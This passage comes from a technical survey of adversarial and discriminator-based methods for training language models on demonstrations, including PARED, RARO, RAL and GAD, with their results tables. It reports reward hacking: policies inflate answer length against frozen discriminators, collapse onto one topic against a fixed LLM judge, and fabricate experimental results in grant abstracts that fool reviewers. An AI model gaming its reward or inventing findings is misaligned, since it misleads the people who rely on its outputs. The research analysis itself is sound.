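In the landlord example, the model starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the curt, short polite and detailed replies, and the demonstrators' frequencies are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With $\lambda=1$, one round matches the demonstrators' frequencies exactly. With $\lambda=0.5$, the first round overshoots to 0.05, 0.18 and 0.77, the second returns to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model keeps alternating between the two. Below 0.5, the overshoot grows with every round. In practice, each round stops well short of the optimum, and Chen and colleagues recommend a larger $\lambda$ as the model approaches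 the demonstrators, but the proof alone doesn't guarantee convergence.

The SPIN experiments started from a version of Mistral 7B that had already been through SFT on 200,000 UltraChat dialogues, and used 50,000 of the same prompts. The average score on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds, with gains of 2.66 points in the first round and 1.32 in the second. Two more epochs of SFT added less than a point. After the second round, SPIN also had a higher average than DPO trained on about 62,000 preference pairs labelled by GPT-4. These benchmarks mostly have fixed correct answers, so the gain is not just in style.

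In one example, the prompt asks how people in Southampton usually commute. The demonstration says that current data is unavailable and that buses have historically been the most popular choice. The SFT model invented exact percentages for cars, public transport, bicycles and walking, but after a round of SPIN the model described the options without numbers. The demonstration was the better answer here, but SPIN labels every demonstration as better, even when the model's own answer is just as good. Zeng and colleagues consider this reasonable if the expert data are of high quality. Chen and colleagues describe their demonstrations as human, but OpenAI's models generated the UltraChat dialogues, so the label still depends on which model wrote the answer. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that a fixed set of demonstrations limits how well the method can perform.

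GSIL, by Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?*, also uses the policy as its discriminator, but classifies each answer separately instead of comparing pairs:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_t}+\gamma\Big)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\Big[\log\Big(1-\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_t}+\gamma\Big)\Big)\Big]$$

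Here $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability, $\beta$ is a scaling factor and $\gamma$ adjusts for the balance between the two classes. SPIN needs pairs because its reward includes an unknown constant for each prompt, which cancels only when one reward is subtracted from another. GSIL doesn't need pairs because its reward, $\log(p/\pi_t)$, makes that constant zero. Any classification loss will therefore work, and the researchers tried several.

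GSIL scored higher than SPIN in ten of the twelve chat comparisons from the Dense-Path REINFORCE experiments, mostly by small margins. Xiao, Li and colleagues credit GSIL's advantage over SFT to the reverse KL divergence, which concentrates probability on the best answers. The advantage may well be real, but this explanation is unproven, because their derivation starts from that divergence and ends with a classification loss. With $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0$, an unrestricted policy would end up at $p$, as in SFT. A real network would settle on whichever policy best separates the two sets of answers, which need not be the one with the smallest reverse KL.

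### Adding some real comparisons

Preference pairs written by one model give a reward model no authorship clue to exploit. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, combine them with demonstrations in a method known as AIHF. It fits one reward $r$ to both kinds of data by maximising

$$w\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[\log \pi_r(y \mid x)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{pref}}[\log \sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))]$$

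where $\pi_r$ is the best policy for that reward under a KL penalty. With $w=0$, the first term vanishes and the problem splits into the two usual stages of RLHF, reward modelling followed by reinforcement learning. With a positive $w$, the two can't be separated, so the algorithm alternates between updating the reward and updating the policy.

In the "Best wishes" example, a reward based only on the sign-off would score well on the demonstration term. But if people choose between replies for other reasons, it would predict their preferences no better than chance, so the preference term would penalize it. Li, Zeng and colleagues have a different motive. A small preference dataset gives an unreliable reward model, and they use demonstrations to fill the gap. They report large gains over existing alignment methods on language models and simulated robots, especially when one kind of data is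 scarce or poor. The method uses more compute than RLHF done in separate stages and still needs some preference labels.

### Matching average features without a discriminator

Energy-based fine-tuning, from Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, dispenses with the trained discriminator. A frozen copy of the starting model reads each answer, and its internal activations a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network become a long list of numbers, $\phi$. The aim is for the policy's answers to have the same average $\phi$ as the demonstrations for each prompt. The policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt, and answer $j$ earns

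$$r_j = 2\,\phi(\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(y) - \frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq j}\phi(\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(\hat y_k)$$

The first term rewards similarity to the demonstration $y$, and the second penalises similarity to the policy's other answers.

In an example with three answers and two features, the demonstration has features (1, 0), two of the answers match it, and the third has (0, 1). The matching answers earn $2-1=1$ each, and the third earns 0. Once all three match, each earns $2-2=0$, so the reward stops pushing the policy to change. If the demonstrations were instead split evenly between the two types and the policy always wrote the first type, the average reward would be $1-2=-1$ for the first type and $1-0=1$ for the second, so training would move the policy back toward writing both.

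The reward is effectively a linear discriminator whose weights are the difference between the demonstration's features and the policy's average, recalculated at every step. Each weight shrinks to zero as the policy's average approaches the demonstration's value and changes sign if the policy overshoots, so the policy can't raise its reward indefinitely by exaggerating one feature. The reward can still depend on who wrote an answer, since the activations reflect style as well as content. It is also less reusable than a reward model because it can't score answers to a prompt that has no demonstration.

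Jelassi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100,000 programming questions with model solutions. When the model gave its single most likely answer, it solved 54.8% of the test problems after energy-based fine-tuning, 48.3% after SFT and 53.5% after reinforcement learning with unit tests as the verifier. When trained on raw Python files, for which no verifier exists, it solved 54.8% with energy-based fine-tuning and 50.4% with SFT. The model also predicted the next token of held-out demonstrations better after energy-based fine-tuning than after SFT, with a loss of 0.207 compared with 0.289, even though SFT optimises this loss. In programming languages absent from training, SFT lowered accuracy from 50.6% to 46.5%, while energy-based fine-tuning raised it to 52.4%.

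Jelassi and colleagues describe the features as semantic, but replacing the frozen model's weights with random ones hurt performance only modestly, and a 7B feature network gave similar results to the 1.5B one. If untrained features work almost as well, much of the benefit must come from matching something simpler than meaning. The policy also trained on continuations of only eight tokens, and the largest policy they tested had 7 billion parameters. Nobody knows whether the approach works for long answers whose quality depends on the whole text.

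### A reward with eight named inputs

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, limit what the discriminator can see. Their method, PARED, reduces each answer to eight numbers:

- scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, each from 1 to 10, from a fixed 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model acting as an LLM judge
- the proportions of five topics, which a standard statistical method extracts from the words in the answer
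- the length in tokens, divided by 2,048.

The discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, for a total of 44 terms. The reward is $\log D$, which is −0.69 for an answer at $D=0.5$, −0.11 at 0.9 and −0.01 at 0.99. Anyone can read the weights to see what the reward favours. The discriminator can't detect "Best wishes" unless the phrase affects one of the eight numbers, and it can't learn any good quality that those numbers miss.

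Two of PARED's inputs are already quality judgments by a large language model, so the demonstrations mainly determine how to weight those judgments against each other and against length and topic.

The task was to answer the same prompts differently for adults and children. GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for each audience, and each audience had its own discriminator. In the first test, the discriminators learned to tell GPT-5.1's answers from those of GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open-weight OpenAI model. A demonstration outscored a random answer from the smaller model 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. These percentages are AUCs, so chance is 50%. Wiliński and colleagues then used the reward to choose the best of 16 answers from GPT-OSS-20B. A separate LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, preferred the chosen answer to a random one in only 58.2% of comparisons that did not end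 in a tie. For adults, the figure was 54.1%, which is not clearly different from chance.

Telling two models' answers apart is easier than ranking several answers from one model. The researchers also note that the 16 candidates were often similar, which left little to choose between. In a control where GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, one with the audience instructions and one without, the AUC fell from 0.875 to 0.676, so the discriminator had partly learned to tell the two models apart. Some of the difference between them is presumably quality, since GPT-5.1 is the stronger model, but recognizing it helps little in choosing among GPT-OSS-20B's answers.

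### Reinforcement learning on the eight-feature reward

PARED refits the discriminator throughout reinforcement learning. Each refit gives half the weight to the original data and half to recent policy answers with their matching demonstrations. The table shows the percentage of comparisons, excluding ties, in which Gemini preferred each trained model to the original Qwen or Gemma model, which had no SFT on the demonstrations. DPO used demonstrations as the chosen answers and saved policy answers as the rejected ones. The direct reward was the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, with no discriminator.

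| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-3B, after SFT | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 4B, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 79.0 | – | 50.1 |
| DPO | 46.9 | 82.0 | 47.1 | 54.2 |
| Direct reward | 72.4 | 73.8 | 68.4 | 75.9 |
| PARED | 72.1 | 85.8 | 51.7 | 61.8 |

On Qwen, PARED after SFT had the highest win rate, 85.8%, compared with 82.0% for DPO after SFT and 79.0% for SFT alone. The 95% intervals of the first two overlap, and Gemini compared each of them with the original model rather than with the other. Without SFT, PARED did no better than directly maximising the two scores, and worse than SFT. On Gemma, directly maximising the scores beat PARED by a wide margin both with and without SFT, so demonstrations did not always improve on an LLM judge's raw scores.

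The gain was larger where SFT had less to learn from. With 500 demonstrations, SFT won 57.9% of comparisons on Qwen, and PARED won about 65% with or without SFT first. With 4,000 demonstrations by DeepSeek-V3.2 on different prompts, SFT won 56.1%, PARED without SFT won 71.7%, and PARED after SFT won 66.6%.

PARED improved on SFT even though its answers moved further from the demonstrations. After SFT, the discriminator could barely distinguish Qwen's answers from GPT-5.1's, with an AUC of 0.52. During reinforcement learning, the distance between the two sets of answers on the eight features rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236. Average length rose from 553 to 648 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain may reflect the judge's preference for a certain style or length. They used only one judge, and their confidence intervals account for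 the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs. Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote all the demonstrations, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with human writing.

### The length shortcut

To see what refitting contributes, the team repeated the Qwen run after SFT with a discriminator that they fitted once and then froze. Average answer length rose from 574 tokens to 1,480 because the frozen discriminator favored longer answers. For adults, it had a weight of 2.57 on length and 2.75 on length squared. Going from 574 to 1,480 tokens therefore adds about 2.4 to its raw output, before interactions with other features, which multiplies the odds it gives to an answer being a demonstration by about 10. The KL penalty could do little to stop this because its weight was only 0.01, so a gain of 0.1 in reward could offset a KL divergence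 of 10 from the reference policy.

By the end, the discriminator's AUC had dropped to 0.076, meaning the policy's long answers outscored real demonstrations more than 92% of the time. The frozen-reward model beat the original Qwen model in 58.1% of comparisons, compared with 79.0% for the model after SFT alone. With refitting, the AUC stayed near 0.54 and answer length near 648 tokens. The judge preferred the refitted model to the frozen-reward model in 84.2% of direct comparisons.

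Dropping the length feature avoided most of the damage with less work. With seven features, the frozen and refitted versions won 83.7% and 84.6% of comparisons after SFT. Without SFT, they won 83.2% and 84.6%, compared with 67.0% and 72.1% when length was included. Wiliński and colleagues warn against comparing across the feature sets, because they judged them in separate batches, but the gap of more than 12 points suggests that including length did harm on Qwen even with refitting.

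Although the effect of refitting was large, the evidence for it as a remedy comes mainly from one pair of runs with one model. When training started from the original model instead of the SFT model, a frozen reward did not cause the same growth in length, and the judge had no clear preference between the frozen and refitted versions.

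## Training a model against a discriminator that learns alongside it

With PARED's discriminator frozen, Qwen's answers grew to nearly three times the length of the demonstrations. Refitting the discriminator kept their length under control. Since late 2025 several groups have gone further and updated the discriminator at almost every training step, as Ho and Ermon did in 2016. In 2018, text generators trained this way performed worse than those trained with maximum likelihood. Now the policy and the discriminator are both large pretrained models, and the policy often writes a reasoning trace before it answers.

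Researchers mainly intend this method for tasks with plenty of good examples and no verifier. Cai and colleagues mention analytical writing and financial analysis, and note that sites such as Stack Exchange already hold many highly rated answers. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* that an expert may recognise a good experimental protocol at a glance, but that turning this judgment into a scoring rule is hard. A fixed LLM judge with a written rubric works for some of these tasks, but a policy trained against it can learn to exploit its weaknesses.

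### One round of training

Bou and colleagues first tried their method on multiplication. A verifier is easy to write for this task, so they could withhold it during training and use it only to measure accuracy. The training data are questions with the correct product and no working. One round looks like this, with made-up numbers:

1. The policy answers "What is 4,827 multiplied by 3,164?" four times, writing a reasoning trace each time. It gives 15,272,628, which is right, then 15,262,628 and 15,372,628, which are each one digit off, and 1,527,263, which is about ten times too small.
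2. A program strips out the traces. The discriminator reads the question with one answer at a time and estimates the probability that the answer came from the reference set. Its estimates are 0.7, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, and these are the rewards.
3. GRPO subtracts the average of 0.4 and divides by the standard deviation of 0.21, which gives adjusted rewards of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes every token of the first response more likely, including its reasoning, and every token of the last one less likely.
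4. The discriminator trains on the four sampled answers with the label "generated" and on four copies of 15,272,628 with the label "reference".

In step 4 the right answer is labeled "reference" four times and "generated" once, so a perfect discriminator would give it a 0.8 probability of being a reference and give each wrong answer 0. In general, a perfect discriminator outputs $p/(p+\pi)$, where $p$ is the probability of the answer among the references and $\pi$ is its probability under the policy. Once the policy is always right, the reward for the right answer has fallen to 0.5, but a wrong answer would still get 0. So when a question has one right answer, a perfect discriminator ranks answers as a verifier would throughout training.

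A real discriminator can't multiply reliably, but it can learn partial checks, such as whether the product ends in 8, because 7 × 4 is 28, and whether it is near 15 million. These checks are useful early in training, when many answers fail them.

The discriminator's ranking differs from a verifier's when a question has several right answers. For example, both 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 and (1 + 2 + 3) × 4 make 24. If the references use the first expression 90% of the time and the policy uses each half the time, the perfect discriminator scores the first 0.64 and the second 0.17. The reward therefore favours correct answers that resemble the references. This preference is a distraction in arithmetic, but it is the purpose of the method for tasks such as writing essays or grant proposals.

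The discriminator must not see the reasoning traces, because the references have none and a trace would identify an answer as the policy's. Hiding the traces also satisfies a condition of Cai and colleagues' proof, that the reward depends only on the question and the answer. In Bou and colleagues' version, a response in the wrong format gets zero reward and never reaches the discriminator, since stray reasoning inside the answer would also identify it as the policy's. The policy's reasoning improves only because training reinforces whichever traces led to high-scoring answers.

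### A discriminator that compares two answers

Cai and colleagues' method, RARO, appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It starts from the likelihood rule for rewards, which raises the reward of expert answers and lowers the reward of the policy's answers. Their discriminator is a language model that reasons about an answer and then gives a verdict, "expert" or "policy". The reward $r$ is the probability of the verdict "expert". To update it they use the identity

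$$\nabla P(\text{expert}) = P(\text{expert})\,\nabla \log P(\text{expert})$$

A policy gradient estimates the right-hand side when the discriminator samples a verdict and earns 1 for "expert" and 0 otherwise. For one of the policy's answers, lowering $P(\text{expert})$ is the same as raising $P(\text{policy})$, so the discriminator earns 1 for "policy". In both cases, it earns 1 for a correct verdict. Maximising the likelihood of the reference answers is now a game in which the discriminator earns reward for telling the two sources apart and the policy earns reward for fooling it. GRPO can train both the discriminator and the policy.

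This basic version trained unstably. As the policy approaches the experts, a lone answer becomes hard to classify and the discriminator ends up guessing, so the policy receives 0 or 1 almost at random. RARO therefore shows the discriminator the reference and the policy's answer side by side, without labels, and allows it to call a tie. On the arithmetic and maths tasks the rewards are:

| Verdict | Discriminator earns | Policy earns |
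|---|---|---|
| The reference is the expert's | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| The policy's answer is the expert's | 0 | 1 |

A discriminator that maximises its reward should pick one answer over the other only when it is more than 55% sure. When two answers are equally good, the policy therefore gets a steady reward of 0.6 instead of one decided by chance.

This pairwise game is a practical fix that the likelihood derivation doesn't cover, and it has side effects. Both players score higher with a tie than with random guessing. If the discriminator can't tell the answers apart more than 55% of the time, its best strategy is to call every pair a tie. The policy then gets a reward of 0.6 whatever it writes, so it learns nothing.

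When a question has only one right answer, the discriminator sees the model's answer and the correct one, unlabeled. If they match, it should call a tie. If they differ, it has to work out which is right. A wrong answer that fools the discriminator more than 60% of the time earns more on average than a matching one, so the method depends on a discriminator that can reason about the problem.

RARO uses a single language model as both policy and discriminator, which saves memory and lets one GRPO batch update both roles. A weight sets how much each role contributes to the loss, and on maths the discriminator's share was eight ninths. Half of the discriminator's comparisons use answers from the current policy, and half use answers from a replay buffer, which stores every answer the policy has given so far.

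### RARO's results

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine four integers to make 24, and GPT-5 wrote the reference solutions. For DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 maths problems, they used only the final answers. For poetry, they took about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation's website and had GPT-5 write a prompt to match each one. GPT-5 also judged whether the model's poem or the original was better. The table shows percentage accuracy on Countdown and DeepMath, and the percentage of wins against the original poems, for versions of Qwen2.5.

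| Method | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 7B | Poetry, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| SFT on the reference answers | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| SFT with reasoning the original model made up | 12.5 | 48.6 | 5.1 |
| Repeated DPO, reference preferred | 40.4 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| RL on the model's own probability of the reference | 2.2 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| GRPO with a verifier | 57.7 | 66.2 | – |

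RARO achieved about 94% of the improvement over the original model that training with a verifier achieved on Countdown, and 60% on DeepMath. With the 1.5B and 3B models, it achieved 55% and 59% on DeepMath.

SFT is a weak baseline here because the references contain no working, which teaches the model to answer immediately. This made the 7B model worse on DeepMath. On Countdown, SFT scored 40.7% however many tokens the researchers allowed for reasoning, while RARO scored 33.1% with 256 tokens, 54.4% with 2,048 and 61.3% with 4,096. RARO's advantage therefore comes from learning to use a long trace. The model trained with RARO also searches in a way that none of the references do. For the numbers 19, 11, 48 and 6, it tried 20 expressions, one of them three times, marking each "too high" or "too low" until it reached 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)).

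Of the three results, only the poetry one used references written by people. GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the human one only 25% of the time, though that is four times the win rate of SFT. The poetry runs were less steady than the others, with rewards that swung up and down throughout training.

The trained discriminator can also choose between the policy's own answers when no reference is available. Cai and colleagues sampled 16 answers per DeepMath problem and ran a knockout tournament in which the discriminator picked the winner of each match. This raised the 7B model's accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. When the original model judged its own answers the same way, its accuracy rose from 44.2% to 50.8%. The policy wrote both answers in every match, so the discriminator must have learned something about correctness.

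The ablations used DeepMath at 1.5B, where SFT scored 35.7%. Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the two smallest drops could be noise.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3 |
| Separate models for the two roles | 39.4 |
| No tie option | 38.6 |
| Discriminator sees one answer at a time | 36.9 |
| Discriminator doesn't reason first | 35.9 |
| No replay buffer | 35.4 |

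Without reasoning, the discriminator called every pair a tie, as expected from its reward structure. Without the replay buffer, training looked normal for about 300 steps, and then the discriminator's reward swung violently. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the policy cycling through old tricks that the discriminator had forgotten. Eventually this discriminator also called every pair a tie. Even the full version called ties on about 70% of pairs, although the policy was right on only 41% of test problems, so many of those ties presumably covered wrong answers. This may partly explain why RARO falls short of a verifier on maths.

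Each RARO step took longer than a step with a verifier, by 15% on Countdown and 32% on DeepMath. RARO also needed more steps, because the discriminator needs training before its rewards are very informative.

### A larger discriminator that answers in one token

Bou and colleagues at Edison Scientific call their method Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL). The discriminator is a separate model, so it can be much larger than the policy. It reads one answer and, without reasoning first, outputs a single token, A for reference or B for generated. The probability of A is the policy's only reward. The discriminator trains by ordinary classification, without reinforcement learning.

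This is close to the design that failed in Cai and colleagues' ablations, where the discriminator needed to reason and see both answers. It may work here because RAL uses the discriminator's probability directly, so an answer at 0.52 still ranks above one at 0.48. RARO instead turns each comparison into a sampled verdict, and an uncertain discriminator does best by calling a tie, which RAL doesn't allow. Bou and colleagues didn't run RARO on their tasks, so this explanation is a guess.

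Using the probability as the reward, instead of the log-odds traditional in adversarial imitation, also keeps rewards between 0 and 1. Answers with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001 differ by only 0.0009, but their log-odds differ by 2.3, a large gap between two answers that the discriminator has equally rejected.

RAL also has an update gate, which gives the policy time to catch up with the discriminator. Before each discriminator update, RAL measures the discriminator's accuracy on the new batch. If a running average of that accuracy is above a threshold, usually 75%, RAL skips the update, for up to 50 steps in a row.

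Three tasks had hidden verifiers: four-digit multiplication; Countdown-Code, a Countdown variant in which the model writes its expression into a Python file; and converting SMILES strings, a text notation for molecules, into chemical formulas, such as "CCO" (ethanol) into C2H6O. The table gives scores in per cent on 800 held-out examples, with 95% intervals of at most ±3.4 points. The Countdown-Code scores are average rewards, which include 0.2 for a readable but wrong submission.

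| Task and policy | SFT | GRPO with a verifier | RAL, discriminator as large as the policy | RAL, best larger discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.5 | 93.8 | 86.1 | 94.9 (4B) |
| Countdown-Code, Qwen3-1.7B | 44.9 | 85.8 | 71.8 | 87.8 (32B) |
| Chemical formulas, Qwen3-8B | 94.5 | 67.9 | 77.3 | 81.6 (32B) |

On multiplication and Countdown-Code, RAL with a large discriminator matched the verifier within the margin of error. Larger discriminators learned faster, and their scores tracked how far off a wrong answer was. On multiplication, the 1.7B and 4B discriminators had nearly caught up with the verifier by 2,000 steps and matched it by 3,000. On Countdown-Code, the 32B discriminator passed the verifier at about 4,000 steps, while the smaller ones levelled off or got worse, so longer training helped only when the discriminator was large enough.

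RAL's runs were longer than the verifier runs, and Bou and colleagues reported the best held-out score from each run. A longer run has more chances at a lucky score, which is a reason to read the results as parity rather than a win for RAL, except on chemistry, where the gap is too wide to call parity.

The chemistry result is probably partly due to a weakness of all-or-nothing rewards, which give GRPO no learning signal when every sampled answer is wrong. A policy that is right 10% of the time gets all eight sampled answers wrong on about 43% of questions. The discriminator still scores some wrong formulas higher than others, and Bou and colleagues found that many more groups produced a learning signal under RAL. But SFT beat every form of reinforcement learning on this task by a wide margin, so a developer with these 18,000 reference formulas would have done best to train on them with SFT.

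### Writing with no verifier

In the next experiment, the prompt asked only for a plausible research abstract, and every reference came from biomedicine, so the policy had to learn the field from its rewards. RAL, with a 14-billion-parameter discriminator, moved nearly all of the policy's output into biomedicine. The output's variety fell at first, then returned to about its starting level.

For comparison, Bou and colleagues trained the same policy against a fixed LLM judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. They told Haiku that the real abstracts were biomedical and showed it a real one beside each generated one. The policy's reward kept rising, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. Their wording differed, so a check for repeated phrases would have missed the collapse. Haiku gave this kind of abstract high scores and, because it was fixed, couldn't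 learn to score it lower. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing the judge, because Haiku also never trained on the references.

The largest experiment used grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The policy, Qwen3-32B, wrote each proposal's abstract from its title, and the discriminator was Qwen3-235B. Biomedical researchers and five LLM judges then saw a real abstract next to a generated one and tried to pick the generated one. The table shows how often they were wrong, and 50% means they could not tell the difference.

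| Writer | Fooled LLM judges | Fooled human experts |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | 35% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 21% |
| SFT on the same abstracts | 4% | – |

The LLM judges give the clearer evidence, since RAL raised their error rate from at most 4% to 35%. The untrained Qwen model already fooled 44% of the human experts, and RAL raised this by 11 points to 55%, a figure with an interval of 9 points either way. The commercial models, which had no training on NIH abstracts, fooled fewer of the human experts than the untrained Qwen model did.

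The fooling rate measures how closely the abstracts resemble real ones, not their quality. The policy sees only a title, yet its abstracts report preliminary results because real ones do. In an abstract on kidney injury, it wrote that its nanomedicine had outperformed a leading drug candidate in mice, though no such experiment took place. That abstract fooled all five LLM judges and most of the human experts who read it. A reward learned from finished documents teaches the policy to write as if the work had been done. As a next step, Bou and colleagues propose giving both models real results.

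### Imitating a proprietary model from its text

Developers often train a small model to imitate a stronger one, which is called distillation. If the stronger model's weights are open, they can match its token probabilities, but a company that sells access to its model usually returns only text. In November 2025, Ye, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft introduced generative adversarial distillation (GAD) for the text-only case in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*.

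GAD's discriminator starts as a copy of the student model with an extra output that scores each answer. It trains with the Bradley-Terry loss to score the teacher's answer above the student's, just as a reward model trains on human preferences. The student trains with GRPO, using the raw score as its reward. Before this training, both models warm up for one pass through the data, the student by SFT and the discriminator by comparing the teacher's answers with the student's.

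The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, which answered 200,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. For evaluation, GPT-4o wrote its own answer to each test prompt and rated both answers from 1 to 10. The student's score is its share of the total, so 50 means equal quality. On held-out prompts from the same collection, Qwen2.5-14B scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after SFT and 52.1 after GAD, while the teacher scored 51.7. The scale makes differences look small. If GPT-4o rated its own answer 8, the gap between 50.6 and 52.1 would be about half a point in the student's rating. On three other sets of prompts, SFT often left the score flat or lowered it, while GAD raised it for all five students. Human annotators also preferred GAD's answers to the SFT model's more than half the time in nearly every comparison.

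Part of the gain may come from longer responses, which LLM judges often reward. GAD's 14B student averaged 439 tokens on the main test, compared with 329 for the teacher and 319 for the SFT model. The student's responses were a third longer than the teacher's, so it was not only imitating the teacher.

Ye and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a discriminator they trained first and then froze. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, the same failure PARED's frozen reward produced. The discriminator that kept learning stayed stable for thousands of steps.

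### When the discriminator forgets

A discriminator that trains only on the student's latest answers can still go wrong. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, starts from the formula for the best Bradley-Terry score, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for an answer to the student's. The score therefore depends on how often the student has recently written that kind of answer.

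Suppose the teacher answers a question correctly 80% of the time, invents a fact 10% of the time and refuses 10% of the time. The student used to invent facts often, but after some updates it mostly refuses when it isn't right:

| Answer | Teacher | Student now | Earlier students | Reward from current answers | Reward with half from earlier students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
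| Invented fact | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.69 | −1.10 |
| Refusal | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −1.50 | −0.92 |

When the discriminator trains on no answers from earlier students, inventing a fact earns the highest reward, because the student now does it less often than the teacher. This reward would be reasonable if training raised the student's share from 5% to 10% and stopped there, but an update can overshoot. The student then starts inventing facts again, the discriminator learns to reject them, and the cycle repeats. If half the discriminator's examples come from earlier students, the reward for inventing facts stays strongly negative.

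Ma and colleagues keep the last 4,096 comparisons, about 16 steps' worth, and draw half of each discriminator batch from them. The student still trains only on fresh answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on GPT-5-Chat's answers and scored the results with three LLM judges on four sets of prompts. Their method beat GAD in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set. Averaged over the prompt sets, the margin for each student and judge was 1.0 to 2.0 points, on the same scale where 50 is parity. The 24 results share prompts and students, so they amount to far fewer than 24 independent tests. In one run, the discriminator's accuracy fell below 50% six times under GAD and once with the stored comparisons.

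Their experiments also tested GAD itself, with mixed results. For Qwen, GAD's average lead over SFT was 1.9 points with one judge, 0.5 with another and 0.1 with the third, compared with 1.65 in Ye and colleagues' own tests. For Llama it was between 1.1 and 2.4, compared with 1.0.

Old examples bias the reward. Once the student matches the teacher, every answer should get the same reward, but a discriminator still trained on worse answers from the past keeps rewarding whatever separates the teacher from those. Ma and colleagues prove that the pool gives a more accurate reward if this bias is smaller than the noise the pool removes, a condition they assume and did not measure. A pool that covers 16 steps keeps the bias small. RAL's grant experiment drew on the last 500 batches. RARO keeps everything, which protects against older tricks but includes answers that the policy may never write again.

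### What each stabiliser prevents

The methods share a set of repairs, each aimed at a particular way for training to fail:

| Stabiliser | Used in | What it prevents | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up for the discriminator | GAD, Ma and colleagues | Uninformative rewards at the start | GAD on Qwen 7B fell from 50.8 to 49.0, below SFT |
| Update gate | RAL | A discriminator so accurate that every answer scores near zero | Not tested separately |
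| Old answers in the discriminator's batch | RARO, RAL on grants, Ma and colleagues | A policy that cycles through forgotten tricks | RARO fell from 41.3% to 35.4% |
| Slow-moving copy of the discriminator | RAL on grants | Sudden jumps in the reward | Not tested separately |
| Comparing two answers | RARO, GAD, Ma and colleagues | Noisy scores for an answer seen in isolation | RARO fell from 41.3% to 36.9%, GAD on Qwen 3B from 48.9 to 47.9 |
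| Tie option | RARO | Coin-flip verdicts between equally good answers | RARO fell from 41.3% to 38.6% |

The slow-moving copy of the discriminator, which supplies the rewards, is a running average that moves 0.5% of the way towards the normally trained copy at each step. It therefore takes about 140 steps for half of any change in the trained copy to reach the rewards. Even with this and a replay buffer, the discriminator's accuracy on fresh abstracts in the grant experiment repeatedly dropped and recovered, while its accuracy on old ones stayed high. This is the pattern to expect if the policy keeps finding new ways to fool the discriminator and the discriminator can still detect the old ones.

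The studies disagree about how large the discriminator should be. Bou and colleagues got better results from larger discriminators on all three verifiable tasks. Ye and colleagues found that a larger discriminator had no effect or made results worse. Going from 7B to 14B changed the 7B student's score from 50.8 to 50.5, and going from 3B to 7B lowered the 3B student's from 48.9 to 47.8. They concluded that the two models should be evenly matched. The update gate used by Bou and colleagues could explain the difference, because it stops a strong discriminator from improving too far ahead of the model being trained, and Ye and colleagues' method, GAD, has no equivalent. The tasks also differ. Extra capacity helps a discriminator check a product or a formula, but in open-ended chat it may only make the teacher's quirks easier to spot.

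### Doing without the discriminator

Training a discriminator alongside the student takes time and memory. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces this with a single round of DPO. It collects one answer per prompt from the student before any training, then runs a short SFT warm-up on the teacher's answers. DPO follows, with the teacher's answer as the preferred one and the student's original answer as the rejected one. SPIN uses nearly the same loss, but it takes its rejected answers from a model that has already been through SFT and collects new ones each round.

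On eight H100 chips, SODA trained Qwen2.5-7B in about 4 hours, compared with 40 for GAD, and used 36.6 GB of memory per chip instead of 50.4. The scores below are on the same prompts and scale as GAD's:

| Student | Before training | SFT | GAD | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 51.5 |
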